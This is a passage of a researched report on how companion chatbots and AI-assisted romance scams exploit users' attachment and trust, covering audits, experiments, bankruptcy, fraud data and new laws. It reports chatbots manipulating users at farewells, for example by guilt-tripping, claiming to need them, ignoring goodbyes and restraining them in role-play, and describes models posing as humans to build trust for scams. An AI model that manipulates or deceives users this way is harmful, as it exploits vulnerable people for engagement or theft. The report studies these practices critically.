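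The researchers then audited six popular apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Chai, Character.AI, Replika and Flourish. They had GPT-4o play the user in 1,200 conversations, each time exchanging four pairs of messages with a companion and then saying goodbye. Six tactics recurred in the apps' replies.

| Tactic | Example |
|---|---|
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" |
| Hinting at something she will miss | The companion mentions a selfie it took today and offers to show her |
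| Claiming to need her | "I exist solely for you. Please don't leave" |
| Pressing her for an answer | The companion demands to know why she is going |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The companion carries on with the previous topic |
| Restraining her within the story | The character grabs her arm and tells her she can't go |

According to the latest version of the paper, the apps used one of these tactics in 37% of farewells. An earlier version gave 43%. Both describe an audit of 1,200 farewells, so the lower figure seems to reflect a revision by the researchers rather than an improvement in the apps. Any such count also depends on where one draws the line between manipulation and affection, since an affectionate relative might also say "You're leaving already?" Rates ranged from 59% at PolyBuzz to zero at Flourish, which is a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras.

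Most conversations contain no goodbye, so a typical user would meet these tactics in fewer than 37% of conversations. If 12% of conversations include a farewell and 37% of farewells draw a manipulative reply, a user would get such a reply in about 4% of conversations, or about once every three weeks if they chat daily. In very long conversations, where half the users say goodbye, the share would be more than one in six.

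To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues ran experiments with 3,300 American adults, chosen to resemble the national population. Participants chatted with a companion chatbot, and when they said goodbye, it gave some a neutral reply and others a manipulative one. The manipulative replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, measured by time, messages or words. But the starting amount was very small, because people who get an ordinary farewell write hardly anything more. If they sent an average of 0.25 more messages each, for example, a fourteenfold increase would bring that to 3.5.

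The researchers traced the extra engagement to curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. Someone offered a selfie may stay to look at it, and someone told that she can't leave may stay to argue. This explanation is less certain than the effect, because the researchers measured people's feelings rather than varying them experimentally. But it shows that engagement can be a poor measure of enjoyment, since angry replies count toward it too.

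The last experiment examined the risks to the company. Manipulative replies made people more inclined to quit the app and criticise it to others, and more likely to think the company could be sued. Needy and coercive replies increased these risks the most. A company that tracked only short-term message counts would keep all six tactics. If it also tracked cancellations, it would probably drop the reply in which the chatbot grabs the user's arm, but it might well keep the one about the selfie. A company acting in its own commercial interest would then drop the tactics that users resent most and keep using those they hardly notice.

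These participants had only just met their companion, so the experiments mainly show the effects of curiosity and ordinary politeness. Someone who has confided in a companion for a year may find "Please don't leave" much harder to ignore, or may have learned to dismiss it. The experiments also measured the intention to quit rather than actual quitting, and people who feel guilty about logging off for the night may feel worse about leaving for good.

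The audit doesn't show that anyone wrote these lines on purpose. Users create most of Character.AI's characters, and a model rewarded for long conversations could learn to produce clingy replies without anyone designing them. A company that never checks for this may still be engaging in what Susser and colleagues call a manipulative practice.

### Replies to users in distress

A reply to someone in distress can also either help her or merely keep her talking. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined about 47,000 messages from conversations with the companion apps Replika and Character.AI and with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Users of the companion apps donated their chats. The GPT-4.1 conversations came from 110 people who talked weekly for four weeks with a version that remembered earlier sessions.

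Software sorted each user message into one of five states *s*, such as distress about an event, distress about oneself, or a request for help. It sorted each reply into one of seven types *a*, such as advice, a question, validation or disagreement. The researchers then estimated π(*a* | *s*), the probability of each type of reply in each state, which describes a chatbot's policy based only on its observable behavior.

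They did this with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward that would best explain a chatbot's behaviour. The inferred reward describes what the chatbot acts as if it were pursuing, which may not be what its developer rewarded.

When users were distressed about themselves, GPT-4.1 was 25 percentage points more likely than Character.AI to offer practical help, and 30 points more likely than Replika. Replika was 22 points more likely than Character.AI to ask a follow-up question. Character.AI had no dominant type of reply, probably because its figures average over many user-written characters.

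Replika's questions are hard to judge because a good question can help a miserable person work out what is wrong, but it also keeps them writing. That second effect is why XiaoIce's labellers gave top marks to replies that drove a conversation forward. GPT-4.1, by contrast, asked distressed users fewer questions over the four weeks, and when they were distressed about themselves, it increasingly set limits or referred them to outside help. This does less to keep users talking, but Chu and colleagues worry about it too, because questions and disagreement can interrupt a person's spiral of bad thoughts.

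Exploratory comparisons suggest that chatbots treat vulnerable users differently. GPT-4.1 asked fewer questions of people who scored high on depression, anxiety and loneliness, and Replika gave more advice to people who were strongly attached to it. Neither pattern looks like an attempt to make money from these users.

Chu and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their audit. People chose which chats to donate, and the GPT-4.1 chats came from a different study with different participants. Replika's 26,492 messages come from only 47 conversations, half of them with about 30 messages or fewer and a few of them extremely long. The software also caught only about a third of the replies that human readers classed as disagreement, limits or referrals, so the chatbots probably gave such replies more often than the audit measured.

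### Charging for intimacy

Companion apps earned $150 million on phones in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as in the first quarter of 2023, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). Of the six apps in the farewell audit, all but Flourish sold premium extras, and PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai also showed ads.

Some companies sell closeness itself. In early 2023, Replika offered a friend for free, but a romantic partner required a subscription of about $70 a year. Ani, an animated companion that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, kept an affection score that rose as the user talked to her and unlocked more sexual behaviour at higher levels. The score resembled a level in a video game and recorded how much attention the user had given the product.

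A companion app can lock a message and charge the user to open it. A user who wants to see what her chatbot partner has sent is in a poor position to compare prices. In January 2025, advocacy groups complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that Replika sent users blurred "romantic" images and offered them a subscription when they tapped one. They also alleged that the app promoted upgrades at emotionally charged moments. These are campaigners' allegations, not a regulator's findings.

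Attachment can raise the price a company is able to charge because a rival's companion is no substitute for the one she knows. If *v* is what a companion is worth to her each month, the most her operator can charge before she switches is:

highest price = rival's price + (*v* of her companion − *v* of a new one)

In an invented example, a user could get a new companion elsewhere for $10 a month. A new one would be worth $15 a month to her, but her current companion, with two years of shared jokes, is worth $45. Its operator could therefore charge her up to $10 + ($45 − $15) = $40. If she could take her chat history with her, and this made the new companion worth $35 to her, the most the operator could charge would fall to $20. This is why an operator might prefer not to let users export a companion, and why it matters whether a user learns the price before or after she becomes attached.

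How a company makes money also affects how much it gains from keeping users talking. Under a flat subscription, every extra message adds to the operator's computing costs but brings in no revenue, so the most profitable customer pays every month and seldom logs in. With advertising or one-off purchases, the operator earns more when users stay longer. A company can still exploit a subscriber who can't bear to cancel, but it has less reason to prolong their conversations.

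Paying for a companion is not necessarily harmful. Conversations cost money to run, and an adult who spends $70 on a year of company he enjoys may be getting good value. The evidence of harm is thin. There appears to be no published trial that randomly assigned attached users to see an upgrade offer at either an intimate or a neutral moment, so no one can say how much attachment adds to spending, or how many people regret it. Companies could easily find out, since they know who paid, when, and what the companion had just said.

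### When Replika and GPT-4o changed

An operator also decides whether a companion continues to exist and in what form. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, Replika's developer, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Within days, Replika companions worldwide began to refuse erotic role-play, which many subscribers had paid for, and characters that had been affectionate the week before changed the subject.

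Users reacted with something like grief, as De Freitas and colleagues note in their farewell study. An earlier paper led by De Freitas, *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), looked at why. Users who felt that the update had ended their companion's identity were more likely to mourn and to think less of the new version. People don't react this way to losing an ordinary feature, such as a font in a word processor, because they don't feel that the program has died.

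Some of this evidence comes from online posts, but experiments supported the same explanation. In March 2023, Luka responded to the complaints by letting users who had joined before February go back to the earlier version.

A similar episode involved a general assistant. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Users protested, many of them saying they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI brought the old model back for paying subscribers. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, promised plenty of notice before any future removal. At the end of January 2026, OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The protests resumed, although only a small minority of users still chose the model every day.

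Neither company seems to have been exploiting anyone by removing these products, since both upset loyal customers and gained little from their distress. The compromise in August 2025 is more awkward, because free users who missed GPT-4o now had to subscribe to get it back. OpenAI may only have wanted to limit the cost of running an old model, but a company that wanted to profit from attachment could deliberately withdraw a companion and then charge users to get it back.

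There is a good case for letting companies change their products even when users are attached to them. Running old models takes computers and staff, and some changes protect people. Erotic role-play was reaching children, and OpenAI had to withdraw a flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025. If attachment gave users a right to keep a companion unchanged, the companions with the most attached users would be the hardest to make safer.

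When companies retire or change a model, they can give users months of notice, explain what will change, let them save their conversations and leave time for a farewell. Two weeks is short notice for someone who has talked to the same model every day for a year. Many participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial took the chance to say goodbye after only a month of short chats.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

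A company can also lose control of its companions. Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets an American company keep operating while it reorganises or sells what it owns. Investors valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. When it filed, it had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

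Character.AI partly blamed legal costs for its bankruptcy, but said in its filings that the business was unsustainable even without them, according to Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays the figures that Koebler took from the chief executive's declaration. Computing cost $13.8 million a month in 2024, $10 million a month in 2025, and $56.1 million in total from January to August 2026, or about $7 million a month. Revenue from all sources never exceeded $5.3 million in a month, and subscriptions never brought in more than $2.8 million.

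Computing cost far more than the company earned. Even eight months of revenue at the record level would have totaled $42.4 million, almost $14 million less than the computing bill, not counting salaries. The company was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month by August, which it described as an improvement.

The states that later intervened in the case put the app's audience at more than 20 million people a month, so computing cost at most 35 cents per user per month, and revenue in the best month was at most 27 cents per user. Bossmann was right that machine attention is cheap, but Character.AI could not recover even this small cost from its users, many of whom were very attached. It moved to cheaper chips and open models, introduced advertisements in mid-2025 and began selling in-app purchases in early 2026, but still ran out of money. Attachment on a huge scale does not guarantee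 profit, though it may push a struggling company to try harder to profit from it.

Disney opened the bidding with $20 million for a non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. It did not want the app, so the characters and everything people had told them were still available to other buyers.

People's chats with relational chatbots are unusually revealing. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) describes tests by two consumer groups in which a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist promised that anything the user shared "stays just between you and me". The chatbot could not keep that promise, because the company stored the conversation and can sell its records in bankruptcy.

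On 14 October, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia told the court what they would want from any buyer. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) sets out their conditions:

- check users' ages by more than the birthdate they type in
- restrict open-ended chats with minors
- remove characters that pose as therapists, doctors or lawyers
- provide safeguards for users in crisis
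- run a privacy programme
- let users opt out of targeted advertising on all their devices at once
- train models on chats only in ways that users or their parents agreed to
- let all users delete their data before a sale
- stop misleading people about safety and about whether characters are human

The draft contract that the company filed on 5 November for buyers of the app contained none of the nine conditions, according to Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. Nine days later the company chose an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day and offered $10 million. The judge accepted the bidder on condition that the company reveal who was behind it. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Dupré (2026) in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

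Forty-two attorneys general objected to a plan to auction Character.AI users' private chats. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) says the sale covered the histories of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The records link each chat to a profile and an IP address, and some accounts carry risk scores the company assigned. Under the proposed terms, the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour requests to delete data, and it could pass the data to a new owner.

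The attorneys general pointed out that the privacy policy had told users "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". Bot Mutiny notes that the policy never promised not to transfer the data, and one of the safeguards in bankruptcy law depends on that promise. A user might understandably not realize that the policy allowed her chats to be transferred if the company was sold.

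The auction took place on 1 December. Smirks and Pangs won the platform with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, and Disney won its licence for $20 million, as the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The Smirks and Pangs bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). That cash comes to less than $1.20 per American account, including the brand, the apps and the models.

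The company denies that this is a sale to a data buyer. It says Smirks and Pangs will keep the platform running and maintain its safety and privacy standards, and that chats are moving so people can keep their accounts and characters. This benefits attached users, because Disney's licence alone would not have kept the app running. The company also says the buyer will not receive the accounts of users under 18 or any associated data.

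That last term meets one of the states' main demands, but only for children the company knows about. The states had warned that Character.AI lacked adequate age checks from 2022 to 2025 and had probably filed many minors' data under adult accounts. If a 15-year-old had typed in a false birthdate, their data would be sold along with the adults' data. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the company stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended chats in 2025, a step it called more conservative than those of its peers. The states replied that this protection also misses minors registered as adults, and that a new owner could reverse it.

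As of 5 December, the court had not approved the sale but had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December. The company expects to close the deal around the end of the month. If the judge gives adults the chance to delete their data first, as the states asked in October, those attached to a character will have to choose between losing their history with it and letting the new owner have their chats.

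## Romance scams and automated trust-building

Romance scams are clearly exploitative, whereas people can disagree about companion apps, whose operators may profit from attachment while giving users company they enjoy. In a romance scam, a criminal starts the relationship in order to steal, and every affectionate message serves that aim. Until recently, a person had to write each message, which limited how many victims a gang could court at once.

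### Where the labour goes

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with five victims and 145 insiders from scam operations in Southeast Asia. Most of the insiders were low-level workers who had survived human trafficking, and 30 were managers, money launderers or other senior staff. The insiders described scams in three stages. Workers first contact strangers and drop those who seem poor or wary. They then befriend or court the rest for weeks or months. Finally, senior staff persuade the victims to put money into a fake investment, usually in cryptocurrency. One victim refused to invest for a long time but gradually gave in as the scammer talked about moving to the same city and building a life together.

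Contact and trust-building take most of the work. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on these two stages. The rest included the people who took the money, as well as upper management, money launderers and technicians. Other compounds may divide the work differently. The handover seems to be common practice, though, because 127 of the 145 insiders described it.

Gressel and colleagues began asking insiders about AI in late 2024. All 34 interviewed from then on used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate messages, improve their tone or draft replies. None described a compound that had fully automated trust-building, and insiders said that trafficked workers still cost less than a model. That comparison dates from 2025 at the latest, and the price of using models was already falling.

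### A week with a person and a machine

Gressel and colleagues tested whether a language model could build trust as well as a person in an experiment on WhatsApp. Volunteers from a university community and its networks agreed to chat with two people for a week, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One of the two was a language model posing as a human. Both partners tried to win the volunteer's trust, but the conversations stayed platonic. Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished, and the others left for lack of time or interest.

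At the end, the volunteers trusted the model more than their other partner (p = 0.007). The model did best on emotional trust, such as whether people felt they could confide in it. The evidence that they trusted it more to keep a promise was weaker (p = 0.076). With 22 volunteers, a p-value of 0.007 implies that the average gap in trust was about 0.64 times the standard deviation of the individual gaps. If those gaps were normally distributed, roughly 16 of the 22 trusted the model more.

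On the last day, both partners asked each volunteer to install a harmless app. The model persuaded 46% of the 22 volunteers and the human 18%, which means ten people (strictly 45.5%) and four. Gressel and colleagues call this six-person difference significant, but that depends on how many people agreed to both requests. If all four who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the model's, an exact test gives p = 0.03. If even one of the four agreed only to the human's, p rises to 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The partners also recommended different apps. The human suggested a puzzle game and the model a productivity tool, which some people may simply have preferred.

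The human side of the comparison is the weakest part. The human partners came from the first author's university, had six hours of training and chatted as part of their regular work. Gressel and colleagues don't state how many there were. If there were only a few, as seems likely in so small a study, one dull conversationalist could have lowered the human scores for many volunteers, and the statistical test doesn't account for that. The partners' skill also matters. In Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments, coached debaters moved opinions twice as far as ordinary online workers did. Real scammers have months of practice and might have matched or beaten the model.

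The volunteers also knew they were in a study. According to the instructions in an earlier version of the paper, the partners introduced themselves as part of the study team, so a request to install an app may have looked like part of the research. This applied to both partners, so it can't explain the gap between them, but it makes ten out of 22 a poor guide to how many people would install an app for a stranger. It is an even poorer guide to how many would hand over their savings, or to what would happen in a romance lasting months.

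After the experiment, the researchers told participants that one of their two partners had been a machine and asked which. Twenty of the 22 chose correctly, although several had earlier dismissed their own suspicions. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, the feeling of having known something all along. That can explain why people felt sure, but not why nearly all of them were right, since guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers. They had evidently noticed real differences between the partners without concluding that one was a machine. A timely warning might therefore help, although picking the machine from two partners is easier than judging whether a single partner is one.

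A separate experiment supports the main result. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert et al. (2026) found that AI created more closeness than people did in emotional exchanges, but only when participants thought it was human. A scammer can keep this advantage by passing the AI off as a person.

### Two networks in Cambodia

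OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam that had automated more than Gressel's insiders reported. The network, very likely based in Cambodia, posed as a dating agency for Indonesian men. A chatbot playing a flirtatious receptionist greeted men who clicked on the agency's advertisements. Later, automated software and human workers using ChatGPT both carried on the conversations, and the men made a series of payments for invented tasks and fees.

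The staff also used ChatGPT for office work. It translated between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and it wrote daily reports listing each victim with an estimate of how much the gang could take in a final payment.

OpenAI judges that the network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. Its main evidence is what the scammers typed, which it could not verify. It also concludes that AI-written text was not the decisive factor in the scams and influence campaigns it examined. In this case, targeted advertising seems to have mattered a great deal, because the scammers still had to find people for the chatbot to talk to.

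A second network, which operated around the Cambodian city of Poipet, mixed romance with fake investments, gambling and police impersonation. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), the network's members used ChatGPT to create personas, translate messages and keep records of workers' debts and fines. Some conversations mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts, so the network seems to have used the model to help manage forced workers rather than replace them.

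### Higher losses or less labour

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts complaints from the public to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The table shows its figures for confidence and romance fraud, a category that also covers scammers posing as a relative in trouble.

| Year | Reported losses | Complaints | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $652.5 million | 17,823 | $36,600 |
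| 2024 | $672.0 million | 17,910 | $37,500 |
| 2025 | $929.3 million | 23,159 | $40,100 |

Losses rose by 38% in 2025, mostly because 29% more people complained. AI may not explain the rise, since ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports losses of $956 million in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Losses then fell to $735 million in 2022. Gressel's insiders said language models became their central writing tool in 2024, but reported losses rose by only 3% that year.

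Only 626 of the romance complaints in 2025 mentioned AI, with losses of $19 million, or 2% of the total. These figures must greatly understate its use, because a victim can't see whether the person writing to her is using ChatGPT. The FBI warns that many victims do not realize how far AI may be involved.

The romance category also misses many scams that begin with a relationship and end with a fake investment. Victims may report these as cryptocurrency investment fraud, which cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, though that total includes scams that involved no close relationship. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, cautions that reported fraud is probably only a fraction of the real amount.

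Automation could reduce a gang's labour without raising victims' losses, or it could let the same staff rob more people. In the Myanmar division, 261 of the 300 staff worked on contact and trust-building. If a model doubled their output, the division could handle the same number of victims with about 170 staff. Alternatively, it could keep all 300, move some to the final stage and handle about 77% more victims, if it could find them.

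Automating conversation may also change whom scammers pursue. They now drop people with little money because weeks of a worker's time cost more than such a victim would yield. If a model handled the conversation, someone with $2,000 in savings could become worth targeting, and there would be more victims, each losing less on average. Cryptocurrency investment fraud fits this pattern. Complaints rose by 48% in 2025 and losses by only 25%, so the average loss fell by about 16%. Romance fraud does not fit, because its average loss rose. Many other factors could have affected these figures, such as the number of active scam compounds or victims' willingness to report, so they do not show that automation has raised losses.

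The evidence that AI saves labour is much better. Every insider whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI was using it for routine writing, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that the groups the company had banned were adding AI to their existing methods instead of inventing new ones. Some scam compounds were also testing software that let one worker write to several victims at once, which could save labour or increase the number of victims.

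The researchers told Wired, in *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (2026), that chatbots could soon take over much of the process, replacing workers who are often victims of trafficking. That would spare some people from forced labour, but it would also leave fewer witnesses, since most of what Gressel and colleagues learned came from workers who had got out. Police would also find it harder to raid gangs that no longer needed to house many workers in one building.

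### What banks, platforms and model providers can detect

Gressel and colleagues ran 250 simulated romance-scam conversations, covering only contact and trust-building, through three filters that developers use to screen messages. The filters flagged some of the conversations, but always for the wrong reason, such as labeling friendly teasing as harassment. A message asking someone whether she has eaten lunch reads the same whether or not the sender plans to steal from her. Two of the filters mainly detect abusive language, so they were unlikely to catch fraud. The third caught nearly all of a set of simulated tax scams, which contain explicit threats.

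Researchers have suggested examining whole conversations for warning signs, such as intimacy that grows quickly and then turns to money. This should work better than checking single messages, but scams are rare among friendly chats, so most of the flagged conversations could be innocent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 10,000 long, affectionate conversations is a scam, and that a detector catches 90% of scams and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it would flag 90 scams and about 10,000 innocent ones. A platform could not reasonably block everyone flagged, but it could show them a warning when someone mentions an investment.

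Gressel and colleagues also propose giving users questions that people answer better than machines do. Such questions become outdated as models improve, and they wouldn't expose the many romance scammers who are human. For the same reason, laws that require chatbots to identify themselves would give little protection against romance scams, even if criminals obeyed them.

Model providers see only part of a scam, and if a gang's senior staff handle the money without AI, providers may see only the friendly messages. But scammers reveal a lot when they use the same accounts for office work, because a report that ranks victims by how much they can still pay is far easier to recognize as criminal than a message about lunch. Some of the Cambodian users gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking ChatGPT for tax advice. Providers would have no such evidence about gangs that run open models on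 their own computers.

Messaging platforms can detect an account that suddenly writes to hundreds of strangers, even if encryption hides what the messages say. OpenAI began investigating the Poipet network after a lead from WhatsApp, and neither company needed to prove that a particular affectionate message was false. OpenAI later shared its findings with other companies and the authorities.

Banks see the payment, which is often the first clear sign of theft. In March 2025, the FBI asked banks to freeze an account that had received $1.3 million from a house buyer deceived by a fraudulent email. When a city government in Oregon sent $6 million to the same account the next month, the receiving bank recognized the problem and the sending bank recalled the money. Reporting an account to banks can work against any fraud in which criminals reuse the account, but this is harder to apply to cryptocurrency,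 which victims can send without going through a bank that could freeze it.

Unlike a deceived house buyer, a victim of a romance scam may also defend the payment. If her bank calls to ask about it, a clerk has a few minutes to make her doubt someone she has trusted for months. The FBI's Operation Level Up tries to reach victims of cryptocurrency investment scams before they send more money. The bureau estimates that the operation has prevented more than $500 million in losses since 2024, about 7% of what Americans reported losing to such scams in 2025 alone.

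## Laws, court cases and design rules

Romance scams are illegal, but companion apps and shops mostly operate openly, and many of the ways they use people's attachment and trust are legal. Lawmakers have therefore had to decide which practices to forbid. Since 2025, new rules have taken effect in the European Union, China and several American states.

### Which chatbots the laws apply to

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The definition depends on what the system can do, regardless of its maker's intent.

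New York's definition is narrower. *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) covers systems designed to simulate a lasting relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about the user's personal life. A system must do all three, so one that never asks unprompted emotional questions might not be covered.

The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (SB 5, 2026) covers chatbots that respond in a human-like way and can sustain a relationship. One of its seven exclusions generally protects a company that supplies a model to an app developer and lets the developer decide how to use it. China has also finalized its rules. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they cover services that simulate a person's character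 and way of talking to provide ongoing emotional interaction.

A shoe shop's chatbot might remember a customer's sore knee, ask how her father's funeral went and get her talking about him. That is close to the behaviour New York's law describes, but all four laws exclude customer service. California's exclusion is limited to chatbots used "only" for such purposes, and the statute does not define customer service. Crowell & Moring's *California's Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* warns that the law may therefore cover some website chatbots. An older California law forbids sellers to deceive online customers by passing a bot off as a person.

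General assistants are a bigger gap, since far more people in Kirk and colleagues' British survey used them for company or support than used companion products. California's law probably covers ChatGPT, because it can meet social needs and has many uses besides productivity. New York's law excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help, so it may not cover the chatbots people most often use for company or support.

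The EU's AI Act has no category for companion chatbots. Its AI disclosure requirement applies to any AI system that interacts directly with people, including a shop's chatbot.

| Law | In force | Applies to an ordinary shop chatbot | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 | Yes, if significant harm is likely | National authorities | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
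| EU duty of AI disclosure | 2 August 2026 | Yes, unless it is obviously AI | National authorities | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| New York | 5 November 2025 | No | Attorney general | $15,000 a day |
| California SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | No | Injured users | No cap; at least $1,000 per violation |
| China | 15 July 2026 | No | Internet regulator and other agencies | About $30,000, or an order to stop the service |
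| Connecticut SB 5 | 1 January 2027 | No, unless marketed as a companion | Attorney general | Penalties for unfair trade practices |

### Telling people that it is a machine

Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) notes that the European duty to disclose a chatbot applies whatever the system's risk class. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but did not postpone this duty. It also gave providers of existing systems until 2 December 2026 to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable way, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains.

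Under the EU AI Act, providers need not tell people they are interacting with an AI system if that is obvious. The law firm Covington reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines gave helpdesk chatbots as an example of systems that may fall outside this exception. When notice is required, people must get it no later than their first interaction, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*.

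California requires a notice that the companion is not human if a reasonable person would take it for one. Operators must always give the notice to users they know are minors, and remind them every three hours to take a break. New York requires a notice for everyone at the start of a conversation, though no more than once a day, and again every three hours. In Connecticut, a companion that could pass for human will need either a permanent notice on the screen or a daily one, repeated hourly for minors and every three hours for adults. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* adds that Washington and Georgia use the same intervals.

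Someone who talks to a companion chatbot for two hours every night spends 60 hours a month with it but never sees a reminder set for three hours. China's interval is two hours, although according to Latham & Watkins the reminder is for users who show signs of excessive dependence.

Most companion users, like Weizenbaum's secretary, already know they are talking to a machine, so these notices give them no new information. Disclosure matters more when people would otherwise be fooled. For example, phone customers bought far less from chatbots that identified themselves. But a user can know that a chatbot is a machine without knowing what its operator wants from her, and even labeling books as sponsored barely reduced the number of people who chose them.

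Evidence on break reminders is scarce. Microsoft's 30-minute timeout on XiaoIce shortened conversations somewhat, but it ended the session, whereas users can dismiss a reminder and carry on. There appears to be no published randomized trial comparing users of companion chatbots who get break reminders with those who don't.

Reminders might also backfire. A woman who has just told her companion that she feels worthless could feel rejected if a message then says it is not human and tells her to take a break. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who said goodbye to the coldest chatbot were the most likely to feel worse about it afterwards. The trial did not test reminders, but the result is a reason to test their wording and timing before imposing them on millions of people.

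Since 1 October 2026, anyone selling an AI subscription in Connecticut must tell the customer in writing whether the company may limit or remove features. This disclosure would have been useful to Replika's subscribers in 2023. Companies can still change a companion, but customers can learn of the risk before they become attached.

### What a chatbot may say

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans harmful manipulation. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, issued in February 2025, set out four conditions, all of which must hold:

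1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. This ban also applies only where significant harm is likely. Loneliness is not on the list because anyone may experience it, but under the guidelines, exploiting it could violate the first ban.

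In the guidelines' examples, a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent, with suicidal behaviour as a possible result, may fall under the ban. An app that uses a human-like manner to keep people engaged does not fall under it if serious harm or unhealthy dependence is unlikely. The Act therefore permits some designs that encourage attachment.

Susser and colleagues count influence as manipulation only if someone intends it to be hidden. Under the Commission's broader view, a system can break the ban by using techniques it learned from human feedback, even if nobody planned them. A provider has a defence if it took suitable precautions and the behaviour was merely incidental. This gives companies a reason to check their own products for clinging replies.

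The main gap is that the harm must be significant. Suppose a chatbot steers a million customers to a £40 insole when a £15 one would do. Together they lose £25 million, but under the guidelines the effect on each individual must be significant, and £25 probably isn't. EU consumer law, which is older, has no such threshold, so a regulator would do better to use that law's rules on misleading and aggressive selling against exploitation that takes a little from many people.

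Connecticut lists forbidden techniques in much more detail, but only to protect minors. Operators must take measures to prevent a companion from using manipulative techniques such as these to prolong a conversation:

- praising a minor excessively or building a romantic bond
- acting lonely, hurt or abandoned when the minor wants to leave
- isolating the minor from family or friends
- encouraging the minor to keep things from a parent or another trusted adult
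- asking for a purchase as a condition of keeping the relationship

These rules cover several of the farewell tactics that De Freitas and colleagues found. A companion that tells a 15-year-old "I exist solely for you. Please don't leave" would probably break them, but it could send the same words to a 30-year-old. The list covers only techniques "intended to extend interaction", which might exempt a clingy reply that nobody designed to have that effect. Another clause forbids optimizing engagement in ways that disregard the list, and may cover such replies.

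China protects adults as well. According to Latham & Watkins, providers may not flatter users excessively, induce emotional dependence, or use emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm them. When someone asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not delay them by continuing the conversation. That rule would cover a companion that ignores a goodbye without using guilt or pleading. It is also much easier to check than the ban on excessive flattery, which leaves providers and officials to guess how much is too much.

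Kirk and colleagues' trial offers some evidence for limiting chatbots' claims to have feelings. Users of a cold chatbot were slightly less likely to end up wanting it more but liking it less, and their emotional health was not detectably worse. But separation distress was highest at moderate warmth, so a weak rule that only toned down the most effusive companions could make users more attached to them.

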